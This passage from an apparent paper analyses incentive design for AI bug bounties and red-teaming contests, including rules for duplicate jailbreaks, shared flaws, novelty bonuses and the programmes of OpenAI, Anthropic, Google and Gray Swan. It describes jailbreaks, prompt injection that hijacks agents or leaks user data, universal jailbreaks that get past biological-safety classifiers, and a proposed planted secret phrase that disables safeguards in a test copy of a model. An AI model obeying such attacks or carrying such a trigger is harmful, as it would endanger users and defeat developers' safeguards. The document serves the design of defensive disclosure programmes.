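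A rule that resists agreements between pairs of reporters must do so whatever their true reserve prices are. So at each step, reporter *j*'s gain from *i*'s higher price can't exceed *i*'s loss from a lie of that size. *j*'s gain from the whole rise is the sum of these gains, so it can't exceed $100, $10, $1 or any other positive amount. The same argument for a falling price shows that *j* can't lose from the rise either, so *j*'s gain doesn't depend on *i*'s price. Since this is true at every reserve price *j* might have, *j*'s chance of selling can't depend on *i*'s price either.

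Goldberg and Hartline note that James Schummer had already found a similar result for rules that resist bribes. In *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024) studied fees for blockchain transactions and considered only collusion that every participant would join willingly and carry out honestly. With a single bidder, they still arrive at posted prices, provided the price isn't too high.

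Posted prices can be expensive for someone who doesn't know the market. Goldberg and Hartline consider a seller with unlimited copies of a product who knows only that buyers' values lie between 1 and *h*. In the worst case, posted prices earn no more than 1/ln *h* of what the best single price would have earned in hindsight. If the highest possible value is 100 times the lowest, that is about 22%. Goldberg and Hartline show that a seller can do better by accepting a small chance that a group could profit from lying. The seller bases its prices on a randomised estimate that a few people are unlikely to shift. This requires many participants, so a developer dealing with only two people who hold the same jailbreak can't use it.

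Their theorem also assumes that one person's sale doesn't affect another's alternatives, which is false when they share a finding. Suppose two holders could sell to different brokers for $3,000 and $5,000, and the developer offers a $6,000 bounty for the first report. Each would report if acting alone. Together, they would get $6,000 from the developer or $8,000 from the brokers, so they would do better to agree to sell to the brokers. The bounty would have to reach $8,000 to remove that incentive.

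Such an agreement is hard to enforce, because either of them could break it and claim the $6,000. If both would sell to the same broker, who needs only one copy, they would get only $5,000 between them, so the bounty is already high enough.

### What counts as the same finding in a language model

Every rule for duplicates requires the developer to decide when two reports describe the same finding. For ordinary software, Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* guide counts a second report as a duplicate if fixing the first flaw also fixes the second.

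Ten places where an attacker can slip commands into a database query usually need ten repairs and earn ten bounties. But if none of an application's 50 pages is protected against forged requests, and switching on one setting protects them all, only the first of 50 reports earns a bounty. Bugcrowd doesn't count a filter in front of the application as a repair, because the faulty code is still there and attackers tend to get around filters.

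A jailbreak cannot be traced to a faulty line of code. Hundreds of differently worded prompts may exploit one weakness, such as a model's willingness to stay in character during role-play. The developer can train the model to refuse or add a filter, but either measure may stop some of the prompts, weaken others and miss the rest. Under Bugcrowd's standard, a filter would not count as a repair. If each new prompt counts as a new finding, a reporter can collect $5,000 ten times for one weakness by rewording the prompt. Treating all role-play prompts as one finding avoids this, but then someone who discovers a different route gets nothing.

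Code4rena's rule is broader. It treats all reports of the same functional vulnerability as duplicates, however the attack works, and lets judges give 25%, 50% or 75% credit to reports that miss the most severe consequence.

Under HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, when a flaw runs through a whole system, the developer pays the first three distinct reports in full and then adds a single bonus for the rest. If seven reports about a small application reveal one underlying problem, three of them earn the full bounty. A later report can also earn a full bounty if it changes how the developer has to repair the flaw.

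HackerOne also treats a way around a completed repair as a new finding, which could be costly for a developer that relies on filters. A reporter with two prompts can submit one for $5,000, wait four weeks for the developer to block it, and then submit the other for another $5,000. HackerOne forbids such stockpiling, but nobody can see which prompts a reporter has kept back. HackerOne also recommends a bonus for reports that include extra bypasses. If the second prompt has an even chance of surviving the repair, and the reporter discounts the future by 2% a week as before, the bonus would have to be about $2,300 to match the expected gain from waiting. Better repairs reduce the necessary bonus because fewer withheld prompts survive them.

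The developer could apply the repair test statistically. Suppose two prompts each work 40% of the time, and the developer repairs the weakness behind the first and then tries the second again. If the second now works 1% of the time, it was nearly a complete duplicate. If it still works 38% of the time, it was a different finding. If it works 10% of the time, a quarter of its original success rate remains, so the developer could pay a quarter of the full bounty for it. This is a version of paying for what each report adds.

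The method has two weaknesses. The second reporter has to wait for the repair, and the payment depends on how thorough the developer was. A broad repair is good for users but turns many pending reports into duplicates. The developer could test the prompts in pending reports on a standard repair that it or an outside assessor chose in advance, though no single repair would suit every vulnerability.

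### Flaws that several developers share

The same flaw can appear in several companies' models. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable and observe that researchers often report them to one developer but not to the others. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive standardised reports, send them to every affected company, and set a delay before sensitive flaws are published.

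*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A reporter who wants to warn every developer must therefore fill in a separate form for each. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only two ask whether the flaw is already public.

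Longpre and colleagues' system, FLARE-AI, replaces these forms with one that has six required fields. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter chooses which developers, security agencies and flaw databases should receive it. The system doesn't store reports by default, partly because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. They haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

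FLARE-AI also lets people report anonymously. This protects researchers who fear legal action, but a developer has to learn who they are at some point if it wants to pay them and know that five reports came from five people.

### Who should pay for a shared flaw

FLARE-AI sends reports to several companies but doesn't settle how reporters are paid. Suppose a jailbreak works on four developers' models, and their bounties for it are $5,000, $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Four separate reports would earn $12,000, or $10,000 after subtracting $500 for writing each one. If the first developer passed its report to the other three and they paid nothing, the reporter would clear only $4,500. Reporters therefore have a reason to avoid a system in which developers share reports but not the cost of paying for them.

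The additivity argument applies here too, with developers in place of accounts. After the cost of writing, a reporter should earn as much from one report sent to four developers as from a separate report to each. With a single form, a total payment of $10,500 leaves the reporter with the same $10,000. If the developers split this total in proportion to their bounties, each would pay 12.5% less than its bounty.

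A larger combined payment also gives reporters more reason to race to be first. The first person to report to any of the four companies receives the full shared bounty, whereas under separate bounties a second reporter could still collect something by reaching another developer first.

The harder problem is that each developer would prefer the others to pay. If every affected company receives the report, the developer with the $1,000 bounty can drop it, save its $875 share and still fix its model. The others can do the same, which would leave reporters with little to gain from disclosure.

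One remedy is to send reports to paying companies first and to the others after a delay. Guo, Yang and Babar's cost-sharing model uses such a delay to persuade companies to contribute. The delay has to be long enough to matter to a company that doesn't pay, and that company's users are exposed during the delay.

HackerOne has a rule for a similar case in ordinary software, where many products use the same third-party component. The reporter first informs the component's owner. Companies that use the component should then pay if the report helped them, for instance by leading them to fix their product sooner than planned. This rule would suit an application built on someone else's model, where the model's developer would be the owner. But when one jailbreak works on several independently trained models, no single company owns the weakness.

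A common fund would work better in that case. Developers could contribute according to how many people use their models, and the fund would pay one bounty for each shared flaw and send the report to every contributor at once. Since no company's contribution would depend on a particular report, none could save money by pretending that a flaw didn't matter to it. A company could still refuse to join, so the fund would need either a legal requirement to contribute or enough large members that they would find the bounty worth paying even if other companies stayed out.

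## Rewards that also pay for the search

All the rules so far apply to people who already have a finding. But a developer also needs people to search for vulnerabilities, and a payment large enough to get someone to report an existing finding may be far too small to get anyone to search for a new one.

### When a search is worth its cost

Suppose a tester is deciding whether to spend a few days looking for a way past a new safeguard. Write *s* for the chance of success, *R* for the reward, *r* for the reserve price and *c* for the cost of the search, including the tester's time. Searching is worthwhile if

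*s* · (*R* − *r*) ≥ *c*

If a search has a 5% chance of success, the reward is $30,000 and the reserve price is $2,000, the search is worth up to $1,400. The reserve price here is the cost of the labour needed to turn a working attack into a proper report. If there is a 50% chance that someone else reports the same flaw first, the search is worth $700, provided the tester learns of the duplicate in time to skip writing the report. If the tester learns of it only after writing the report, the search is worth $650.

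The smallest reward that makes a search worthwhile is *r* + *c*/*s*. If each search costs $1,000, this tester needs a reward of $22,000 to start searching, but would report a finding for $2,000 once they had it. The difference is $20,000 because it takes 20 searches on average to produce one finding.

The condition treats the reserve price as a cost. If the reserve price is instead a broker's offer of $2,000, the search is worth 5% of the full $30,000, or $1,500, because the tester would have nothing to sell the broker without searching. In general, we have to add the value of the finding's best alternative use back inside the brackets. Outside buyers therefore encourage testers to search, even when the developer ends up with the finding.

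A developer that knew every reserve price could buy all existing findings without paying any rent, but then nobody would have a reason to look for more. In the earlier example, where the developer's best bounty was $6,000, 60% of finders sell and gain $3,000 on average. If their reserve prices are true costs, a tester with a 5% chance of success can expect to gain $90 from a search, before search costs. If searching costs $100, nobody searches, so the bounty that was best for buying existing findings produces no new ones. A bounty of about $6,325 would raise the expected gain to $100, enough to cover the search.

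A developer can also pay for the search directly. Wang and colleagues mention that Google occasionally gives grants to researchers, often its most successful ones. Like a tester's retainer, a grant should continue after disclosure, and the developer has to trust the recipient to search.

### An honest rule that can end the search

Suppose two red-teamers have the same finding, and the buyer takes it from the one who asks for less but pays the price the other asked. This can make honest pricing a dominant strategy, as explained in the discussion of duplicates, but it can also leave both red-teamers unpaid for their search.

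Suppose the developer's ceiling is $30,000 and every tester has a reserve price of $2,000. A sole finder gains $28,000. If two testers find the flaw, the price is $2,000 and neither gains anything.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the flaw exists, a search costs $500, and anyone who searches will find the flaw if it exists. A tester who searches alone expects a net gain of $900. If two search, each loses $500, so a tester who is sure that someone else is searching will not search. If the developer instead pays whoever reports first, two searchers each expect a net gain of $200.

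In a public programme, testers don't know who else is searching. If they all reason alike, each of two testers searches 64% of the time under the rival's-price rule, and there is a 13% chance that neither does. In a large crowd, each tester worries more that others are searching, and the chance that nobody searches rises to about 36%. Paying the first reporter lowers that chance to about 7.5%.

Paying the first reporter also wastes effort, since an average of 2.6 people in the large crowd then search for a flaw that one could have found. The rival's-price rule comes much closer to one searcher on average. It also rewards people correctly in one sense, because a second copy of a finding adds nothing for the developer. But testers can't coordinate, so a developer that uses this rule could help by assigning different parts of its system to different people.

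### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Wang and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on how rewards affect the number of findings. They studied Google's main bounty programme, where rewards had hardly changed since 2013, and a programme for its cloud products that split off in October 2024. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 but did not change rewards for the lowest-priority products. The data cover January 2023 to December 2024 and contain 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used two Google programmes with unchanged reward tables, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software, which received 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers.

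After the increase, the main programme received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month (95% confidence interval 4 to 22), a rise of 37%. In the comparison programmes, the number rose only from 14.9 a month to 16.5.

Wang and colleagues also calculated elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the payment brings 20% more bugs.

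| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Most sensitive targets | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The response was strongest for the most sensitive targets, where rewards rose most, but its size is very uncertain. Bugs in these targets made up only about 1% of the total before the increase, so a few extra reports change the estimate a lot. Some of the growth also came from redirected effort, since the share of bugs in ordinary Google applications fell by about half.

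The elasticities use the average amount Google paid, which depends on the mix of bugs as well as the reward table. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the tables stayed the same. The figure for all bugs is therefore a rough guide to the effect of raising posted rewards.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same. But a small group of them found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and nobody in this group had moved over from another Google programme. Veterans (anyone who had submitted a report before the increase) also found more of the bugs in the most sensitive targets and wrote more of the exceptional reports.

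Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers who come across bugs while using Google's products, and that a minority are professionals. This fits the search condition, because someone who stumbles on a bug didn't have to search for it, so a reward that already makes reporting worthwhile doesn't need to be higher. A professional weighs the reward against weeks of work and against what other companies pay.

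The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than a before-and-after comparison suggests. Wang and colleagues fitted separate trends to the months before and after the reward increase and measured the jump in reports between them in July. For all bugs, the jump was 10 a month, but the interval ran from −8 to 28, so it could easily have been zero. For the most sensitive targets, it was 2.3 a month, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.03). When they left out cloud bugs, about 40% of the main programme's earlier total, the overall jump disappeared, but the jump in high-value bugs remained. Publicity for the new cloud programme may have brought in some of the extra reports, while a large grant in December 2024 drew leading researchers away from ordinary bug hunting. The number of flaws available to find may also have changed.

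The study measures the supply of reports, but not whether researchers report honestly. An extra report in August could come from a new search or from a finding that someone had withheld because the old reward was too low. Serious bugs can take months to find, so the immediate jump in reports for the most sensitive targets could reflect withheld findings. Six months of data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

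Other evidence suggests that money has a limited effect on the total number of reports. Oyama and colleagues cite an analysis by Sridhar and Ng of more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne, which found that bounties typically had little effect on how many reports came in. They also cite a study of the influx of bug hunters during the COVID-19 pandemic, when duplicate reports rose disproportionately and reduced the expected reward for valid work.

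All these studies describe people working mostly without AI. If a tool cuts the cost of the earlier search from $1,000 to $50, the smallest reward that makes it worthwhile falls from $22,000 to $3,000. Google's changes to its rewards in 2026 follow this logic. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google lowered payouts for Chrome and raised the top Android reward to $1.5 million, to concentrate on flaws that AI has trouble finding. Google still expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how, by October, Google had stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, one of the two that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, because of a surge of automated reports, many of them invalid.

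### Searching in a race with attackers

A developer may want people to search harder simply because attackers are searching too. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* models a winner-take-all race in which experts can find severe flaws, non-experts look only for minor ones, and attackers look only for severe ones. The company announces its bounties, and then everyone chooses how hard to search.

For severe flaws, let *n* be the number of experts, *m* the number of attackers, *K* the chance that a severe flaw exists, *p* the bounty and *v* the value of the reputation that comes with it. Let *c* measure how quickly the cost of searching rises with effort. In equilibrium, each expert's effort is

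*K*(*v* + *p*) / (*c*(*n* + *m*))

An attacker's effort has the same form, with the gain from an attack, *W*, in place of *v* + *p*. Each searcher therefore does less as the field grows. If an attack costs the company *L* and both sides have the same search costs, the company's best bounty is

½(*L* + *W* − *v*) − *c*(*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* − 1)/(2*mK*)

For example, suppose there are five experts, ten attackers and an even chance that a flaw exists, with *c* = 2, *L* = 100, *W* = 40 and *v* = 10 in the model's units. The first part of the formula is 65 and the second is 42, so the best bounty is 23. If attackers stood to gain 50 instead of 40, the bounty would rise from 23 to 28. If reputation were worth 20 instead of 10, it would fall from 23 to 18, so public credit can replace some of the cash.

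The experts in this model have no reserve price and always report the vulnerabilities they find before an attacker does. The bounty pays them to find vulnerabilities first, so it rises with the attacker's gain even though no expert would sell to an attacker.

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* also gives a formula for how many experts to invite to a private programme. The recommended number is always smaller than the number of attackers, and usually about half of it, because each expert puts in less effort when more are invited. This advice doesn't follow from the paper's profit function, because the derivation substitutes the best bounty, which depends on the number of experts, and then treats it as fixed while that number changes.

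By the formula, a company facing ten attackers should invite about five experts. But if the bounty in the example stays at 23, going from five experts to ten lowers the company's expected cost of attacks and bounties from 38.2 to 31.6. Each expert searches less hard, but together they search more, so attackers find fewer flaws before they do. In the model by Oyama and colleagues, losing experts also increases the damage, even when experts outnumber attackers. A limit on invitations may still make sense if extra reports are expensive to process.

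### Planting a flaw to find

A tester who searches a well-defended system may find nothing because it has no flaws. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* suggests that the organiser plant a flaw and offer a prize for finding it too. This raises the chance that a search earns a prize, although the planted flaw has no value in itself.

One of the paper's examples, converted into dollars, has two testers, each with a search cost equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10,000. There is a 50% chance that a flaw exists. If it does, a tester who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. The developer values finding it at $20,000 but has only $5,000 for prizes. If both testers find it, a random draw decides who gets the prize.

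| | No planted flaw | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for the real flaw | $5,000 | $3,400 |
| Prize for the planted flaw | – | $1,600 |
| Highest cost at which a tester searches | about $1,210 | about $2,220 |
| Chance that someone finds a real flaw | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Developer's average gain after prizes | $882 | $1,111 |

In this example, every searcher is certain to find the planted flaw. Moving $1,600 to it helps because a tester who searches alone is sure to receive that money, but would collect the prize for the real flaw only a quarter of the time. One planted flaw is enough, since its only purpose is to attract searchers and the one that is easiest to find does this for the least money. With a prize budget above about $9,400, the developer wouldn't need a planted flaw.

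If a real flaw existed only 10% of the time, planting a flaw would raise the developer's average gain from $37 to $49. That is a larger percentage improvement, but the developer gains little from searching such a system either way. Planting adds the most dollars when real flaws are likely and valuable but the prize budget is small.

In the model, a single search covers both the planted flaw and the real one. In practice, a tester might find an easy planted flaw in ten minutes, collect the prize and leave. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide the planted flaw where finding it takes the kind of work that also uncovers real flaws. Testers would then be less certain to find it, which makes it less attractive.

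Testers also need proof that the planted flaw exists and, if it carries the smaller prize, that the developer isn't passing off a real flaw as the planted one. To provide this proof, the developer can publish a cryptographic commitment before the search starts. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, which the developer can open later but can't alter. In a language model, the planted flaw could be a secret phrase that makes the model ignore its safeguards, planted only in a test copy so that ordinary users are never at risk.

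A developer who plants a flaw can also count the people who report it, which gives some idea of how many are searching seriously. The developer can read those people's other reports first, since they have shown that they can find something real.

### Paying for novelty

Even when many people search, they may all look in the same places. In 2024, Rehse and colleagues proposed rewarding red-teamers for novelty as well as harm to spread them out. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) describes two experiments in which they later tested the idea.

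The researchers recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After passing a comprehension check, participants held three conversations with a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and tried to make it produce harassing messages. A moderation tool from OpenAI immediately scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1. To measure novelty, the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated its distance from the most similar earlier reply.

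The control group's bonus depended only on the harassment score. The other group saw both scores and received a bonus proportional to their product. In the first experiment, novelty ran from 0 to 1, so this group could never earn more than the control group for an equally harassing reply. In the second, novelty ran from 1 to 2, so this group could never earn less. At $1 per point, a reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty score of 0.3 on the original scale would have earned 80 cents in the control group, 24 cents with the first novelty bonus and $1.04 with the second.

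The main measure in both experiments was harassment multiplied by novelty, using each participant's best reply in each conversation. Rehse and colleagues had predicted that the novelty bonus would raise this score, but the control group scored higher (*p* = 0.025 and *p* = 0.037). Participants with the bonus were significantly worse at producing harassment, and their best replies were slightly but not significantly more novel. The *p*-values for the main measure come from one-sided tests in the opposite direction to the prediction. Two-sided tests would give roughly 0.05 and 0.07, so the evidence that the bonus did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help.

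In the first experiment, the novelty group produced more novelty-weighted harassment per euro of bonus. Part of that advantage is automatic, because the group's pay formula could only reduce the bonus. In the second experiment, the novelty group earned more per reply and produced less per euro. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages in both experiments, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain the results. Rehse and colleagues think participants struggled to pursue two goals at once when harassment alone was already hard to produce.

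The bonus led people to write somewhat more varied prompts than the control group and to cover clearly different subjects, but the model's replies were not consistently more varied. People can learn from a single novelty score that they are repeating familiar ideas, but not what to try next.

The platform recorded every message, so nobody could hide or delay a finding, and the experiments test only how people search. In an ordinary bounty programme, a novelty bonus would also affect reporting. It gives people a reason to report promptly, because a finding becomes less novel as similar reports arrive. But a reporter's first finding also reduces the novelty of a similar second one, and the reporter will hide the second if the reduced payment is below the reserve price for that finding.

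The participants were members of the public attacking one small, old model, and skilled red-teamers might handle two goals better. When Rehse and colleagues looked only at replies above a minimum level of harassment, the novelty group's replies were consistently more novel, and at some cut-offs they also scored higher on the combined measure. A developer could therefore try paying the novelty bonus only for findings that pass a fixed test of harm, although neither experiment tested that payment scheme.

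## Current AI bounties and prize contests tested against the conditions

All the large AI developers that pay for findings post a reward or a maximum rather than asking reporters to name a price, so reporters can't gain by misstating one. Their programmes differ more in how they treat additional findings, delay, unfinished attacks and extra accounts.

### OpenAI's security and safety bounties

OpenAI runs one public bounty for conventional security flaws and another for AI-specific ones. It raised its security rewards at the start of November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, gives these terms:

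| Part of the reward | Amount or rule |
|---|---|
| Critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or Codex | Up to $30,000 |
| Exceptional critical flaw | Up to $100,000 |
| Exceptional critical flaw with every bonus | Up to $172,000 |
| Midpoints of the medium, high and critical ranges | More than four times as high as before, on average |
| High-quality report | A multiplier on the base bounty |
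| Loyalty | Five tiers, with larger bonuses at higher tiers |
| Newly launched features | Short campaigns with their own bonus pools |

Both bounties run on Bugcrowd. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, which a company can override, only the first person to report an unknown flaw qualifies for a reward, and only if the flaw leads to a change in code or configuration. Each person may have only one account. Submissions are confidential, and Bugcrowd may close a report if its author doesn't answer questions within seven days. Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* requires the original report to include a full description of the flaw, a working demonstration and the steps to reproduce it, which stops people from claiming a flaw with a vague placeholder and filling in the details later.

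In a version of its programme page that predates the current rewards, OpenAI starts from Bugcrowd's severity scale but says it can change any rating, and promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one. On the same page, it tells reporters to submit findings promptly and keep them confidential until it agrees to their release, which it aims to do within 90 days.

OpenAI (2026) opened the newer safety bounty in March for problems such as prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's data, harmful actions by agents, and leaks of OpenAI's own secrets. To qualify, a prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks don't qualify. The journalist Quinn reported a top reward of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for the security bounty at the time. OpenAI's staff can move a report from one bounty to the other, so their choice of category can matter more to the reporter than the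 severity rating.

### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic run private programmes that pay for the most powerful jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably makes a model break its rules, whatever the request.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all five questions in a fixed set about biological dangers, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. Testers apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the April rules covers every prompt, answer and finding.

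Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne and asks testers to get past its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous answers. Participants need an invitation or a successful application, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's maximum reward was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay from spring 2026, puts it at $35,000 for a novel technique that gets answers to a predetermined set of biological questions.

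Fixed questions make it harder for the developer to underrate a finding, because both sides can see whether the model answered. The developer still decides whether an answer is detailed enough and whether a technique is novel.

### Google's AI programme and Gray Swan's Arena

Google pays up to $20,000 for an AI vulnerability, according to the same essay. It pays the most for reports of harmful actions by an AI system and leaks of sensitive data. It pays less for lower categories, such as leaks of less sensitive information, and for less important products, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in the research tool NotebookLM. Google also accepts reports of model theft and of attacks that use one account to manipulate another user's AI system, but it pays nothing for jailbreaks or hallucinations.

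Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for AI developers, runs prize contests on a platform called the Arena. In October 2026 it launched its largest contest, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants used prompt injection to try to hijack AI agents in simulated environments, which Gray Swan monitored. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Gray Swan also holds private contests, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements.

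Kahn gives the size of the prize pool but not the formula for dividing it, so the table below includes two common methods, prizes by rank and shares by points.

| Programme | Does a false price help? | Does each further finding add pay? | Can waiting pay? | Do unfinished attacks pay? | Can extra accounts pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security and safety | No | Yes, if it leads to a change | Yes, for a higher tier, a campaign or an expected increase | At a lower rate or not at all | Not for duplicates |
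| OpenAI, universal jailbreaks | No | Not under the April rules | Yes, for a higher reward or a new model | At OpenAI's discretion | Not for the same jailbreak |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | No | Yes, if it is novel | Yes, for a higher reward or a new model | Possibly, since $35,000 is a maximum | Not for the same jailbreak |
| Google, AI flaws | No | Yes, if it is eligible | Yes, if reporters expect an increase | At a lower category's rate | No, if only the first report earns money |
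| Gray Swan, if it pays by rank | No | Only if it improves the rank | Yes, until rivals have shown their scores | Only if they score | Yes |
| Gray Swan, if it pays by points | No | Yes, but less when rivals score more | Not within the contest | Only if they score | No |

### What a reporter gives up by submitting

OpenAI requires disclosure to be unconditional, so a reporter can't outline a flaw and ask for a price before handing over the details. Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* assign four penalty points for an extortion threat, enough for a suspension. When the reporter hands over the finding before being paid, only a payment that doesn't depend on the price they name can make honesty dominant, so refusing to negotiate is consistent with the theory.

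But reporters who submit also give up the right to publish. Bugcrowd's confidentiality rule covers duplicates and rejected reports as well as successful ones. If publishing a prompt injection could earn a reporter reputation worth $1,500, submitting it instead would be worthwhile only with at least a 20% chance of the safety bounty's $7,500 maximum, before counting the work of writing the report. Bugcrowd advises people to contact the company directly if they want to keep their publication rights for a flaw outside a programme's scope.

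Paying only for flaws that lead to a change adds another risk for reporters. A company may confirm that a flaw is real but decide not to change anything, and the reporter then loses both the bounty and the right to publish. The rule does save the company from paying for trivial flaws, and a company that made the change secretly would be violating the terms.

### A second universal jailbreak

A reporter will disclose every finding only if each additional one raises their pay by at least its reserve price. Under its April rules, OpenAI promised the main reward only for the first universal jailbreak, so a tester who had two could expect at most a discretionary award for the second.

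That tester could save the second jailbreak for the next model. OpenAI's April and July announcements were 11 weeks apart. If a withheld jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on a new model 11 weeks later and winning $50,000, it is worth about $8,000 today at the earlier discount rate of 2% a week. To get both jailbreaks at once, a developer would have to pay at least that much extra for the second. The July announcement offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and doesn't repeat the word "first". If OpenAI pays for every distinct one, testers would no longer have this reason to withhold a second.

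Bugcrowd also makes researchers promise to disclose everything they find. Such promises are normally hard to enforce, but testers usually attack these models on the developer's servers, where the developer can record their prompts. One aim of Anthropic's programme is to test whether its monitoring detects vulnerabilities. If a developer could take back a $50,000 reward from a tester caught withholding a jailbreak worth $8,000, a 14% chance of detection would be enough to make withholding unprofitable. Monitoring is less useful against someone who developed the technique on another company's model.

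### Back-payment after an increase

When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, it applied the new ranges to reports awaiting a decision. Pogorelec adds that OpenAI promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days, including any difference in the loyalty award.

The back-payment removes the reason to delay a report when an increase is near. Suppose a finding is worth $5,000 now and $20,000 in two weeks. If OpenAI pays on the day of the report, reporting now brings $5,000 immediately and $15,000 two weeks later, which together are worth about $19,400 today. Waiting brings $20,000 in two weeks, worth about $19,200 today. Without the back-payment, reporting now would bring only $5,000.

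The 30 days run from the award, not the report, so slow decisions extend the protection. If OpenAI took six weeks to decide, someone who reported ten weeks before the increase would still receive the new rate.

Earlier reporters get no such protection. Someone who knew about the increase 26 weeks ahead could wait 22 weeks, collect $5,000, and receive the other $15,000 four weeks later. That plan is worth about $12,100 today, more than twice as much as reporting immediately.

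Few outsiders know the date of an increase, but they can still expect one. Let *g* be the chance each week that the bounty rises to *a* times its present level, *n* the number of weeks of back-payment, and δ the weekly discount factor. A reporter with no fear of rivals gains by waiting another week if

(*a* − 1) · *g* · (1 − *g*)ⁿ · δⁿ⁺¹ > 1 − δ

A report made today qualifies for back-payment if the increase comes within *n* weeks. Waiting another week to report moves that deadline back by a week. The left-hand side is the value of the extra week of coverage, and the right-hand side is the cost of receiving the present bounty a week later.

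For a fourfold increase and a discount rate of 2% a week, waiting without any back-payment is worthwhile if *g*, the weekly chance of an increase, is above 0.68%, or about 30% over a year. Four weeks of back-payment raises that threshold only to 0.76%, or about 33% over a year. A 30-week window would remove the reason to wait for everyone who thinks the increase is equally likely in any week, however likely they think it is. More patient reporters would need a longer window.

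A longer window is expensive, though. If a company has been awarding $50,000 a month and quadruples its rates, each month of back-payment costs it $150,000 for findings it already has.

OpenAI announced the back-payment together with the increase, too late to change what earlier reporters did. It mainly affects what people expect next time, and they would have more reason to rely on back-payment if the programme's rules included a standing promise of it. The July announcement that doubled the universal-jailbreak reward mentions no back-payment. A tester who had such a jailbreak ten weeks earlier and knew the increase was coming would have gained by waiting if the chance of still being able to claim the reward was above 61%. Anthropic's two increases give testers further reason to expect a higher reward if they wait.

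### Loyalty tiers and timed campaigns

If reporters move up OpenAI's loyalty tiers by submitting valid findings, they have the same reason as newcomers at GitHub to submit minor findings first and save the most valuable ones, even if the base rewards never change. If a 20% bonus began after three accepted reports, for example, a newcomer with a $30,000 finding would gain $6,000 by submitting it after reaching that tier, and would be willing to wait up to nine weeks.

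The tiers encourage complete disclosure because each finding brings a reporter closer to a larger bonus. They also discourage reporters from spreading findings over several accounts, since that would delay the bonus. But two people could reach a bonus sooner by sharing one account, which Bugcrowd forbids.

OpenAI could remove the advantage of saving the best finding for later by applying a new tier's bonus to everything the person had reported in the past year. The order of reports within the year would then hardly matter, but people could still earn more by sharing an account.

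Campaigns for newly launched features give reporters less opportunity to hoard findings, since nobody can find a flaw in a feature before getting access to it. The risk is greater if the campaign starts after the launch, or if a general technique works on both old and new features. A 25% bonus is worth waiting about 11 weeks for if the reporter is sure the finding will survive. OpenAI could start each campaign on the day of the launch, or pay the bonus on any report made since the launch.

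OpenAI's own search for flaws makes waiting to report riskier. Its engineers use the company's models to find vulnerabilities and test repairs, and on 2 November OpenAI announced another internal security sprint with researchers from the security firm Cathedral. If a reporter sees a 5% chance each week that someone else finds the flaw first, the 25% bonus is worth a wait of only about three weeks. This risk probably discourages much hoarding, but it doesn't make prompt reporting dominant.

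### Unfinished attacks

Some programmes pay nothing for a stage finding. Bugcrowd strongly advises against reporting certain minor web flaws unless the reporter can demonstrate a more serious attack that uses them. OpenAI's safety bounty similarly requires reports of most agent misbehaviour to show plausible and material harm. If the first stage earns nothing and another week of work costs $1,000, a reporter does better to keep working in secret whenever the weekly chance of reaching a $30,000 finding is above about 3.4%.

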